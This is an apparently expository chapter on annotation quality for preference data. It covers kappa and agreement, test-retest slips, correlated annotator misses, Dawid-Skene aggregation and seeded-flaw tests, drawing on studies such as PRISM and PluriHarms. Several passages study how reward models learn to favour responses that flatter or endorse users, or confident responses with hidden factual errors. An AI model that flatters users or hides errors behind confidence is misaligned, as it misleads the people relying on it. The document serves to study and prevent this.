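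An agreement coefficient does not measure whether annotators are right. In PairPref, two annotators judged whether a remembered preference should guide the assistant in each situation, and they agreed 99.25 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. Lu and colleagues then compared these judgments with the stored labels in a sample of 200 pairs. Both annotators supported the stored label in 180 pairs and agreed on the opposite label in 16. The researchers had rewritten many of the situations without updating the labels, and the annotators' judgments matched the stored labels in all 93 unchanged pairs. The annotators were therefore probably right about the 16, but their kappa would have been the same if they had been wrong about all of them.

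### Asking the same annotator again

Two annotators can disagree because of random slips or because their opinions really differ. Test-retest consistency, which measures how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again, helps to separate these causes, since settled opinions should be the same both times.

Few researchers have measured how often people repeat their own choices between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal memories and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68.0 percent). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9 percent) where they had first called the response "much better", and in 17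 of the 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it "slightly better".

These participants were judging which answer they themselves would rather receive, so 68 percent is surprisingly low. It is also imprecise, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent, and that interval is too narrow because only ten people supplied all the repeats. The gap between "much" and "slightly" could easily be due to chance. Not every change was a reversal, because an answer of "about the same" on the second occasion also counted as a change.

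A simple model turns the figure into an error rate. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and slips with probability e on each occasion. Her two answers match if she slips both times or neither time:

consistency = (1 - e)² + e²

A consistency of 68 percent gives an e of 0.2, so one label in five would be a slip. Some participants may have changed their minds in the three days, in which case slips were rarer.

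How a developer sets up the repeats affects what they measure. Someone who always clicks on the left response will be perfectly consistent if the responses stay in the same positions and perfectly inconsistent if they swap. The annotator also needs the same information both times. In *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons*, an early study of translation software, Resnik and Melamed asked one annotator to judge 400 pairs of French and English words twice, first without context and then with sentences in which the words appeared. She accepted 57.75 percent of the pairs the first time and 69.5 percent the second. The new information probably caused much of that change. If she had repeated the task without the sentences, she might have looked very consistent, and nobody would have known that the missing context could change her judgments.

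Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in individual annotators' ratings in two existing datasets, both of which used a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated responses from AI models, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. Neither dataset had enough planned repeats, so the researchers looked for similar prompts that the same annotator had happened to rate. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. They compared prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a gap of at least 15 points between one annotator's scores as an inconsistency, because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the shifts in individual annotators' scores.

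By this standard, scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent). The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4 percent in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few unreliable people. For PRISM, the overall rate is a safer figure than the median, because the median can be so much higher only if a minority of consistent annotators supplied most of the similar pairs or if it leaves out people with no inconsistencies.

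The strictest test in PRISM covers annotators who scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 met this condition, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by probable cause:

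| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no real preference | 25 | The three scores for the greeting |
| The annotator formed a preference on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| The annotator misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
| The annotator had a real but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a response that agreed with a political statement |

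The inconsistencies are real, but this breakdown is much less certain. The researchers inferred people's states of mind from the content and assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. That assumption largely explains why all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges are in the top row. The sample contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common missing preferences are in PRISM as a whole. The researchers also matched the prompt, response and model but apparently not the earlier conversation, and the same words may deserve different scores at different points in a conversation, as when "Hi there!" greets a new user or appears halfway through.

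No annotator in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the lower threshold of 0.7 matters a great deal. Only seven pairs of prompts met it, and about 100 people rated them. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a reactor's safety systems.

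In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it concerned younger children. An annotator who scored these prompts 20 points apart in the expected direction may have read them carefully, but her scores still count as inconsistent in the 35.7 percent figure. The three equivalent pairs account for only about 82 of the 240 inconsistencies. The 29 percent inconsistency rate on those pairs is therefore a better estimate of how much wording alone affected the scores, though three pairs are a small sample for estimating a general rate.

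The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This does not prove that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the pattern could arise automatically, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether leaving out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

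They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. A developer is therefore unlikely to find consistent annotators by screening for these traits, and needs to include repeated items to measure consistency. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms are a poor guide to how consistent preference labels would be, because a rating can move by 20 points without changing which of two responses an annotator would choose.

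### What agreement can establish

High agreement puts a limit on random error. Suppose two annotators slip independently and equally often, and every disagreement is due to a slip. At 80 percent agreement, each annotator slips on about 11 percent of pairs. If some disagreements are real differences of opinion, slips must be rarer, so 11 percent is the upper limit. This helps a developer decide how many labels to pay for on each pair. The agreement rate doesn't limit how often both annotators make the same mistake together.

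Repeated items make the estimate more precise. Suppose annotators in the family advice dataset repeat their own choices 90 percent of the time but agree with each other only 70 percent of the time. Slips alone would make two people with the same opinions disagree on 10 percent of pairs. The observed disagreement is 30 percent, so they must also hold different settled opinions on about 25 percent of pairs. The 10 and 25 add up to more than 30 because slips sometimes hide a difference of opinion. More training is unlikely to remove these differences, and under the specification they should stay in the data. If annotators repeated their own choices only 70 percent of the time, slips could explain all of the disagreement, and the developer should pay for more labels per pair or make the task easier.

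Agreement also indicates whether annotators apply the instructions the same way, particularly if the developer calculates it separately for each question and compares how often each annotator answers yes. If annotators agree about false statements but some flag an unkind tone three times as often as others, the instructions about tone need revision.

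## How annotators can agree while all missing the same category

Suppose the family advice dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 900 of them, the response that reads better is the correct choice. In the other 100, as in the pair about the sister, the response that reads better has a hidden flaw serious enough to make the other response the correct choice. Annotators work separately and sometimes slip, so each picks the response that seems better to her 90 percent of the time. On a flawed pair, she recognises the flaw with probability r. If she does, the correct response seems better to her; otherwise, the flawed one does. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they let us compare what the developer can see with what the annotators got right.

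### Agreement at different levels of recognition

An annotator can reach the correct choice on a flawed pair in two ways. She can recognise the flaw and not slip, or miss it and slip onto the correct response. Her chance of a correct choice is therefore:

p = 0.9r + 0.1(1 - r) = 0.1 + 0.8r

Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement on flawed pairs = p² + (1 - p)²

On ordinary pairs, agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, whatever the value of r.

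| Recognition (r) | Correct labels on flawed pairs | Agreement on flawed pairs | Agreement on all pairs | Correct labels on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 82% | 82.0% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 58% | 79.6% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 78.8% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 58% | 79.6% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 82.0% | 90% |

Agreement is 82 percent and kappa is 0.64 both when no annotator recognises the flaw and when every annotator does. But if a developer trains annotators to look for the flaw and raises r from 0 to 0.5, agreement falls by about three points while the share of correct labels rises by four. A developer who judged the training by agreement would probably abandon it. Agreement falls much further on the flawed pairs alone, from 82 to 50 percent, but the developer would have to know which pairs those are to measure it.

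An r of 0.5 can mean that every annotator notices the flaw half the time, or that half the annotators always notice it and the rest never do. Both cases produce the same table, but showing annotators the same items twice can separate them. In the second case, annotators would repeat their own choices on 82 percent of flawed pairs but agree with one another on only 50 percent. Repeated items don't reveal a flaw that every annotator misses, because at r = 0 annotators agree with themselves and with each other equally often.

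Real response pairs vary in difficulty, a response can have several flaws, and annotators usually agree less often than in this example. But the symmetry in the table doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It arises because annotators who all overlook a flaw agree with each other as often as annotators who all see it.

### Votes and unanimous labels

Many developers collect three labels per pair and keep the majority. On ordinary pairs this raises correct labels from 90 to 97.2 percent. On flawed pairs at r = 0, the majority is correct only if at least two of the three slip:

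3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Taking the majority vote of three annotators lowers the share of flawed pairs labeled correctly from 10 to 2.8 percent, and using five lowers it to 0.9 percent. The dataset as a whole still improves, from 82 to 87.8 percent correct, and two separate panels of three would agree on 94.6 percent of pairs. A developer who looked only at these totals would miss the decline on flawed pairs. Voting helps on flawed pairs only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.75 it raises the share labeled correctly from 70 to 78.4 percent, and at r = 0.25 it lowers that share from 30 to 21.6 percent.

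A stricter policy is to keep only the pairs on which annotators agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes this as a common strategy with AI judges. With three annotators, it keeps 657 of the 900 ordinary pairs (73 percent) and, at r = 0.5, 25 of the 100 flawed pairs (25 percent). Flawed pairs therefore fall from 10 percent of the dataset to about 3.7 percent (25 of 682).

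The dataset looks very clean because 98 percent of the labels that survive this filter are correct. But half of the 25 remaining flawed pairs have the wrong label, and the developer has discarded the other 75, where annotators' disagreement was the only sign of a problem. If r is 0, the filter keeps 73 flawed pairs, which still make up 10 percent of the data, and nearly all of them have the wrong label.

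### What a reward model learns from a shared miss

At r = 0, annotators choose the flawed response 90 percent of the time. The score difference that best fits those labels is the log odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 in favour of the flawed response. The gap between the better and the worse response on an ordinary pair is also 2.2, so the labels do not distinguish the two kinds of pair. At r = 0.5 the gap on flawed pairs is zero, and at r = 1 it is 2.2 in favour of the correct response. Keeping only unanimous triples at r = 0 triples the gap to about 6.6, because the odds become 0.9³ to 0.1³.

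In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how this kind of error affects the language model. A shift in the score gap multiplies the odds that the trained model writes one response rather than the other by exp(shift/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Moving from r = 1 to r = 0 shifts the gap by 4.4. If λ is 1, the odds of the flawed response are then 81 times what they would be if annotators had noticed the flaw. The formula describes an ideal optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it.

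Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider much smaller shifts. They hypothesise that distressing work makes annotators favour responses that validate the user, but they offer no direct evidence that this has happened. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, whose preferences move by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference from 50 to 53 percent and the score gap by only 0.12. Whether or not the hypothesis is true, they are right about the more general point that errors in the same direction survive averaging even if annotators make them independently.

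In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated how such errors affect the usual test of a trained model. They generated 3,000 items, each with a known correct label out of five and one feature that helped predict it. They corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. They repeated this at 200 levels of corruption, which gave kappas from 0 to 1.

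The network did not learn the random mistakes, so they did little harm, and its accuracy was higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. But when the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas the corrupted test labels made it look more accurate than it was. When the feature predicted the labels very strongly, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. When the feature predicted them weakly, it could happen even above 0.8, the usual threshold for good data.

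The simulation was deliberately simple, with one feature and one kind of systematic mistake. It makes kappa look better at detecting mistakes than a shared miss would. The simulated annotators didn't all overuse the label on the same items, so their mistakes still lowered kappa, whereas a shared miss at r = 0 doesn't lower it at all.

The family advice dataset has the same testing problem. Suppose a developer tests two reward models on fresh labels from annotators who never recognise the flaw. A model that always favours the response that reads better is right on 90 percent of pairs and matches 90 percent of the labels. A model that is right on every pair matches only 82 percent of the labels, because it contradicts most of those on flawed pairs, so the developer would choose the worse model.

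Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements. One test they suggest is to check whether two annotators' labels are still related on the items where they disagree. This test doesn't work for a choice between two responses, because annotators who disagree must have chosen opposite sides. Reading the disputed pairs is more useful. At r = 0.5, two annotators disagree on 162 ordinary pairs and 50 flawed ones, so flawed pairs make up 24 percent of the disputed pairs but only 10 percent of the dataset. Someone who read a few dozen disputed pairs would have a good chance of spotting what the flawed ones have in common. At r = 0, flawed pairs make up 10 percent of the disputed pairs, the same as in the whole dataset, and there is no pattern to find.

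Automatic searches for labelling errors have the same weakness. They often flag labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), which studied labels for search results, warns that such searches can miss errors that the model and the annotators share. If r = 0 and each pair had one label, ten of the flawed pairs would be labelled correctly by accident, and the search would flag those ten correct labels as mistakes.

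### When agreement is evidence of validity

Agreement is good evidence that labels are correct if annotators are right more often than wrong and err independently. Both conditions hold in the family advice dataset at r = 1, where two annotators who agree are both right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8 percent. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) relies on the same conditions when it treats people's rate of disagreement as a good indicator of how often they are wrong.

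With three annotators, a developer can even work out how accurate each one is without knowing a single correct answer. If two annotators have accuracies a and b and err independently, then:

2 × agreement - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)

Suppose the first two annotators agree on 82 percent of pairs, and each agrees with the third on 74 percent. The three equations then give accuracies of 90, 90 and 80 percent. They also have a second solution of 10, 10 and 20 percent, because annotators who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as annotators who are nearly always right. Assuming that annotators do better than chance rules out the second solution.

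The condition has to hold for each category of pair, not just on average. At r = 0, annotators are right on 82 percent of all pairs, far better than chance, but on only 10 percent of flawed pairs. Their errors are also not independent over the whole dataset, because so many fall on the same 100 pairs. Two annotators are both wrong on 9 percent of pairs, compared with 3.2 percent if their errors were unrelated. As a result, the labels they agree on are correct 89 percent of the time, not 98.8 percent.

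The conditions hold at least roughly for many categories. Any annotator who reads both responses will notice that one is in the wrong language or stops mid-sentence, and most disagreements about such pairs will come from haste. The accuracy estimates also tolerate some departure from independence. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* reports that its methods were still very useful on real tasks of unequal difficulty. The conditions are least likely to hold for flaws that a fluent response hides, which are the flaws a developer most needs the labels to catch.

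### Why Dawid-Skene models do not repair a shared miss

A developer may want to give more weight to labels from better annotators. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. A Dawid-Skene model starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each annotator gives each wrong answer, then revises the labels by giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of the field and states its key assumption, that annotators' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. The model also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on all items with the same true label. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for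 Crowdsourcing* (2015) criticises this assumption because some items are harder than others.

Suppose five people label every pair in the family advice dataset. Four never recognise the hidden flaw and the fifth always does. Any two of the four agree on 82 percent of pairs, and each agrees with the fifth on 75.6 percent. From these rates, the equation for agreement estimates an accuracy of 90 percent for each of the four and 82 percent for the fifth. A Dawid-Skene model would reach the same estimates with enough data, so it would give the least weight to the only person who recognises the flaw. The real accuracies are 82 percent for each of the four and 90 percent for the fifth.

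The developer could not detect the error from the model's fit. The model fits perfectly because the five people's choices are independent of one another given which response reads better. But it has estimated only which response reads better, and it outputs that estimate as the correct label.

A similar problem can arise when annotators hold different views. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied a Dawid-Skene model to DICES, a collection of safety judgments in which each annotator has an identifier. The model treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its estimates on "unsafe". The dissenters in DICES may have had different values rather than noticed something the majority missed, but a model given only the labels cannot distinguish between the two.

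Adding annotators who miss the same flaw makes a Dawid-Skene model more confident but not more accurate. If three of the people who never recognise the flaw choose the same response, the model puts the probability that they are right at 99.9 percent, and if five do, at 99.998 percent. The true probability stays at about 90 percent however many join them, because a tenth of the pairs are flawed. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that methods that treat annotators as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if a bias persists from one check to the next. Their example is a preference label in which each new judge favours the longer response.

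As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose keeping two explanations open, that the label is correct or that a shared bias supports a wrong one. When another check of the same kind would probably give the same result under both, their procedure switches to a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label or an arbitrator's decision. In their simulations, this lowered the expected cost of errors and checks by a modest average of 4.65 percent, compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. But their proof that the procedure is optimal assumes known parameters, including how strongly a bias affects judgments, which someone who doesn't suspect the bias can't supply.

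Other models add a hidden variable for each item, which in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) can stand for difficulty, topic or a shared failure. At r = 0.5, such a model might detect a group of pairs with unusual disagreement. At r = 0, no method that uses only the labels can detect the group, because the labels have exactly the same statistical pattern as at r = 1.

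Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests often measure the same biomarker, and that ignoring this connection biases the estimates. Some models allow for it, but Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that the usual ones are difficult to implement. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. By analogy, a Dawid-Skene model is a reasonable way to find careless annotators and usually a better guide than any single annotator, but its confidence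 does not prove that the labels cover every category.

### Recruiting people who make different mistakes

Recruiting a more diverse group of annotators makes it more likely that at least one will recognise a given flaw. James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree strongly while amplifying shared biases, and cites research that found large differences between countries in how people labelled hate speech in English.

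A developer who takes a majority vote needs more than one annotator who recognises the flaw. If one annotator in five always recognises it, the majority is correct on only 4.7 percent of flawed pairs, compared with 77.5 percent if three do. A single such annotator's disagreements with her colleagues are much more useful than her vote, because they are a good place to look for a missing category. Flawed pairs are 10 percent of the dataset but 34 percent of the pairs on which she and any one colleague disagree.

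Common ways of managing annotators discourage dissent. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed annotators tried to reach high agreement because they felt others would not accept their data otherwise, even though several acknowledged that agreement doesn't imply correct labels. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of managers who blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them. Under such a rule, an annotator who recognises a flaw the others miss would be among the first to lose work. Under the specification for the family advice dataset, nobody loses work for dissenting.

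Annotators from different backgrounds can make the same errors. People of every age and region may find a warm, fluent message persuasive, and all of them see it on the same form with the same instructions. Training can also make their mistakes more alike, as in the *Max-MIG* (2019) example of junior experts whose mistakes are highly correlated because the same senior expert advised them. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured how correlated preference annotators' judgments are.

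The best measurements available concern AI judges. Hossain and colleagues compared the choices of language models with trusted labels for pairs of responses and calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. They converted the average correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

Five smaller open models, each given two different prompts, served as ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.21, and together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In the family advice dataset at r = 0, the correlation between two annotators' errors is 0.39, so five annotators would provide about as much information as two independent ones. The formula measures how much information is lost to shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues stress that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

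They also tested leading models from several companies. On one benchmark, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from Google alone (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were much less accurate. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, while three of the leading models on their own reached 93.3 percent. People may behave quite differently from language models, but the result is a good reason not to assume that visible differences between judges, such as who made them or where they live, are the ones that matter for their errors.

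Uncritical agreement with the user may be particularly hard to remove by balancing the annotator pool. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general even when the prompts cover both sides of an issue, because annotators may favour whichever response endorses the user. It predicts that, if people's liking for agreement with themselves is a major cause, the bias will be strongest when annotators label responses to their own prompts. Recruiting equal numbers from two political camps would not help if each camp rewarded agreement with its own prompts. The main question for the family advice dataset asks annotators to imagine that they wrote the message, which could produce a milder form of the same bias.

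The quotas in that specification for age, gender, region and education are meant to make the labels representative, but they may do little to make them independent. A developer could add annotators who are more likely to question the user's account of her sister, such as people who have worked as family mediators or whose own relatives have cut them off. A few of them could work from instructions written by someone outside the project, so that they don't inherit the same assumptions. The developer would have to test whether they recognise the flaw more often than other annotators, using pairs whose flaws are already known.

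## Testing whether annotators recognise a category

A developer can test whether annotators recognise a flaw by showing them responses known to contain it. In a seeded pair, someone has placed or confirmed the flaw in advance, so the correct answer is known independently of the annotators.

The test measures an annotator's sensitivity, which is the share of flawed responses in which she reports the flaw, and her specificity, which is the share of clean responses in which she reports no flaw. A developer needs both figures, because an annotator who flags every response has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

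### Building and using seeded pairs

Factual errors are the easiest flaws to add to an answer. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer from each pair of long answers. They tried not to change its style, and they corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. Three annotators then compared the answers and, excluding ties, preferred the more accurate one 76.83 percent of the time on average.

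The 76.83 percent figure overstates how often annotators recognise the errors, because an annotator who notices no error can still choose the right answer by luck. If annotators recognise the errors with probability r and otherwise choose each answer half the time, the share of correct choices is r + (1 - r)/2, so 76.83 percent corresponds to an r of about 54 percent. The recognition rate over all pairs may be even lower, because the figure excludes ties, and an annotator who sees no difference may well choose a tie.

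In the family advice dataset, a developer could write two versions of a response. One says the sister doesn't care about the user, and the other says the user feels her sister doesn't care. Length, warmth and everything else stay the same. The developer should also include flawed responses from a model that wasn't asked to produce the flaw, because planted flaws can be unusually easy to spot.

Specialists then confirm the flaws. Under the specification for this dataset, two counsellors would judge each version separately, without knowing which one has the planted flaw. The developer would keep only the cases where both give the expected answer and report how many were dropped. Dropping disputed cases makes the test easier than ordinary work, so it probably overestimates annotators' sensitivity in that work.

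The specialists can miss flaws too. *JuICE* (2026) is a test of how well AI judges identify cultural errors. To build it, researchers recruited 44 native speakers from four countries and had two of them independently mark the errors in each response. A model also suggested errors that people might have missed, and both native speakers checked its suggestions. Counsellors could use the same procedure, although they might reject a correct suggestion for the same reason that they missed the flaw.

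Annotators should see the seeded pairs during ordinary work, at about the rate at which the flaw normally occurs. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators missed more targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's answers reduced misses in most conditions, but the effect of rarity remained. A special batch in which half the pairs contain the flaw would therefore overstate how well annotators spot it in ordinary work. Keeping the rate at 3 percent requires a lot of labelling, since annotators must judge 1,000 pairs to see 30 seeded ones.

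The order of the questions also matters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall quality scores from two groups of annotators. One group had just checked the same responses for a list of errors, and its scores were more closely related to those errors. An annotator should therefore choose between the responses as usual before anyone asks her about a particular flaw, because the question may alert her to something she would normally overlook.

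An annotator's choice and her later answer measure different things. To see whether a flaw affects choices, a developer can show the flawed version to half the annotators and the clean version to the rest, each beside the same alternative. If the clean version wins 90 percent of the time, then under the earlier model of recognition the flawed version wins with probability 0.9 - 0.8r, where r is the recognition rate. If the flawed version wins 66 percent of the time, r is 30 percent. The true rate could be higher, because some annotators may notice the flaw and still prefer the flawed response.

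If many annotators report the flaw when asked but it made no difference to their choices, they either overlooked it while choosing or thought it unimportant. Showing them notes on both responses, as in the example about the sister, helps to distinguish these explanations. If they don't report the flaw when asked directly, adding a question to the form won't be enough. The annotators need training, or a specialist has to judge that category.

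### What a small test can show

Suppose annotators detect none of the flaws in 30 seeded pairs. If their true detection rate is s, the probability of this result is:

(1 - s)³⁰

If the true detection rate is 10 percent, the probability of no detections in 30 pairs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. A developer who sees no detections in 30 pairs therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 10 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs approximates this upper limit.

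The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for larger tests. They are slightly wider than the approximation suggests because they allow for error in both directions.

| Seeded pairs | Interval if annotators detect none | Interval if they detect 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 to 11% | 42 to 75% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% | 50 to 69% |
| 300 | 0 to 1% | 54 to 65% |

Thirty pairs are enough to show that annotators nearly always miss a flaw, but too few to show whether training raised their sensitivity from 60 to 75 percent. If five annotators judge the same 30 pairs, they give 150 answers, but the confidence intervals should still reflect a sample of 30 pairs, because several annotators will miss the same well-hidden flaw.

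Sensitivity also needs to be reported separately for each category, because the average can look acceptable even when annotators miss every flaw in one category. If they detect 95 percent of the flaws in each of five categories and none in the sixth, their average is 79 percent.

### Lay judgments of emotional support

The clinically trained raters in *What Users Cannot See* provided a reference for the kind of flaw in the sister example. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It wrote three replies to each post, one without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist.

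For the comparison with lay judgments, 94 adults in the United States each read one post and its three responses in random order. They rated how helpful and desirable each response was and marked which of nine behaviours it contained, using an adapted experts' rubric. Three of the behaviours counted as endorsement: agreeing with the user's view of events, agreeing with the user's moral judgment, and intensifying the emotion. The rubric's examples include "They clearly don't respect you" when stated as fact.

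Each of the 90 responses received about three lay ratings, and the two experts independently coded 60 of them. The table compares the lay majority with the verdicts on which both experts agreed:

| Behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The 60 percent is the 18 of 30 confirmed endorsements mentioned earlier. The specificities suggest that lay raters missed more endorsement because they were more reluctant to report it, whereas the researchers conclude that lay raters have particular difficulty identifying it. Lay raters detected most of the soothing partly because they reported it so readily, including in 41 percent of the cases where both experts said it was absent. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, accounts for this. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection,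 and here it is 0.45 for soothing, 0.47 for reframing and 0.46 for endorsing. By this measure, lay raters distinguished endorsement from its absence about as well as they did the other two behaviours.

Missed endorsements count as misses whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If annotators are reluctant, a developer could ask them to flag doubtful cases, though this would produce more false alarms. Even at the current 86 percent specificity, a rare flaw would produce many false alarms. If 30 of 1,000 responses had the flaw, annotators with these rates would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 136.

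The lay raters also had definitions and questions about each behaviour. Annotators who only choose the better response have neither, so their sensitivity to endorsement may well be below 60 percent.

On a scale from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings averaged 2.73 for the default responses, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than 0.5, and the estimated difference was 0.10. Yet in the full set of nearly 9,000 responses, the friend endorsed the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and the user's moral judgment 7 points more often. The researchers see the similar ratings as evidence that user preferences don't reflect this difference.

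This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratings could easily have come out as they did even if raters had noticed endorsement and disliked it. If raters took a full point off every response that endorsed the user's interpretation, and the 13-point gap also held among the 90 responses, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13. The researchers also acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user unfairly.

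The experts' judgments are a weak reference for endorsement. Their weighted kappa was only 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing, so another pair of experts might reject some of the 30 confirmed cases or find others. Because lay agreement on endorsement was close to zero, the study shows that lay annotators missed the category, but not that high agreement concealed this.

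### Factual errors in confident responses

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors. The models they used are now obsolete, but the test is still useful. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or assertively, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in 1,500 responses, and checked 300 responses themselves.

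| Style of response | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in | Researchers reported factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures exclude responses in which the model refused to answer. They are overall rates, so they don't show which errors the crowdworkers found. But even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they found only about one in five errors in ordinary responses and about one in eleven in assertive ones.

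The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the rise from 20.3 to 24.6 percent is about two responses and could easily be chance. The gap between the two groups is much too large to be chance. The effect of tone has more support, because crowdworkers also reported fewer errors in responses that other annotators had rated as more assertive, whatever the hidden instruction was.

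The researchers acknowledge that they weren't a strictly unbiased reference. They also took particular care over their annotations, while the crowdworkers had little time. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. In that time they had to check two responses for seven kinds of error. Many of the misses may reflect the pay and the deadline, which a developer can change, rather than an inability to recognise a false statement.

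In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and annotators rated them lower than the alternative more than 97 percent of the time. Passing this check did not mean that annotators could find factual errors. In the same experiment, one group marked errors and another scored overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did.

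Hosking and colleagues describe agreement in that experiment as good, with an AC1 ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. The annotators seem to have agreed with each other while missing a category, which should worry a developer. However, the agreement figures come from a different sample than the researchers' own error counts, and they measure agreement on error reports, not preference labels.

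The AC1 of 0.64 is also less reassuring than it appears, because annotators who each flagged a random 16 percent of responses would get the same score. The researchers combined four annotators' flags by majority and counted ties as half an error. Under that rule, random flags at this rate would mark about 7 percent of responses as false, close to the actual average of 6 percent. The annotators' agreement on factual errors may therefore have been little better than chance, though this doesn't prove that they were guessing.

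### The missing study

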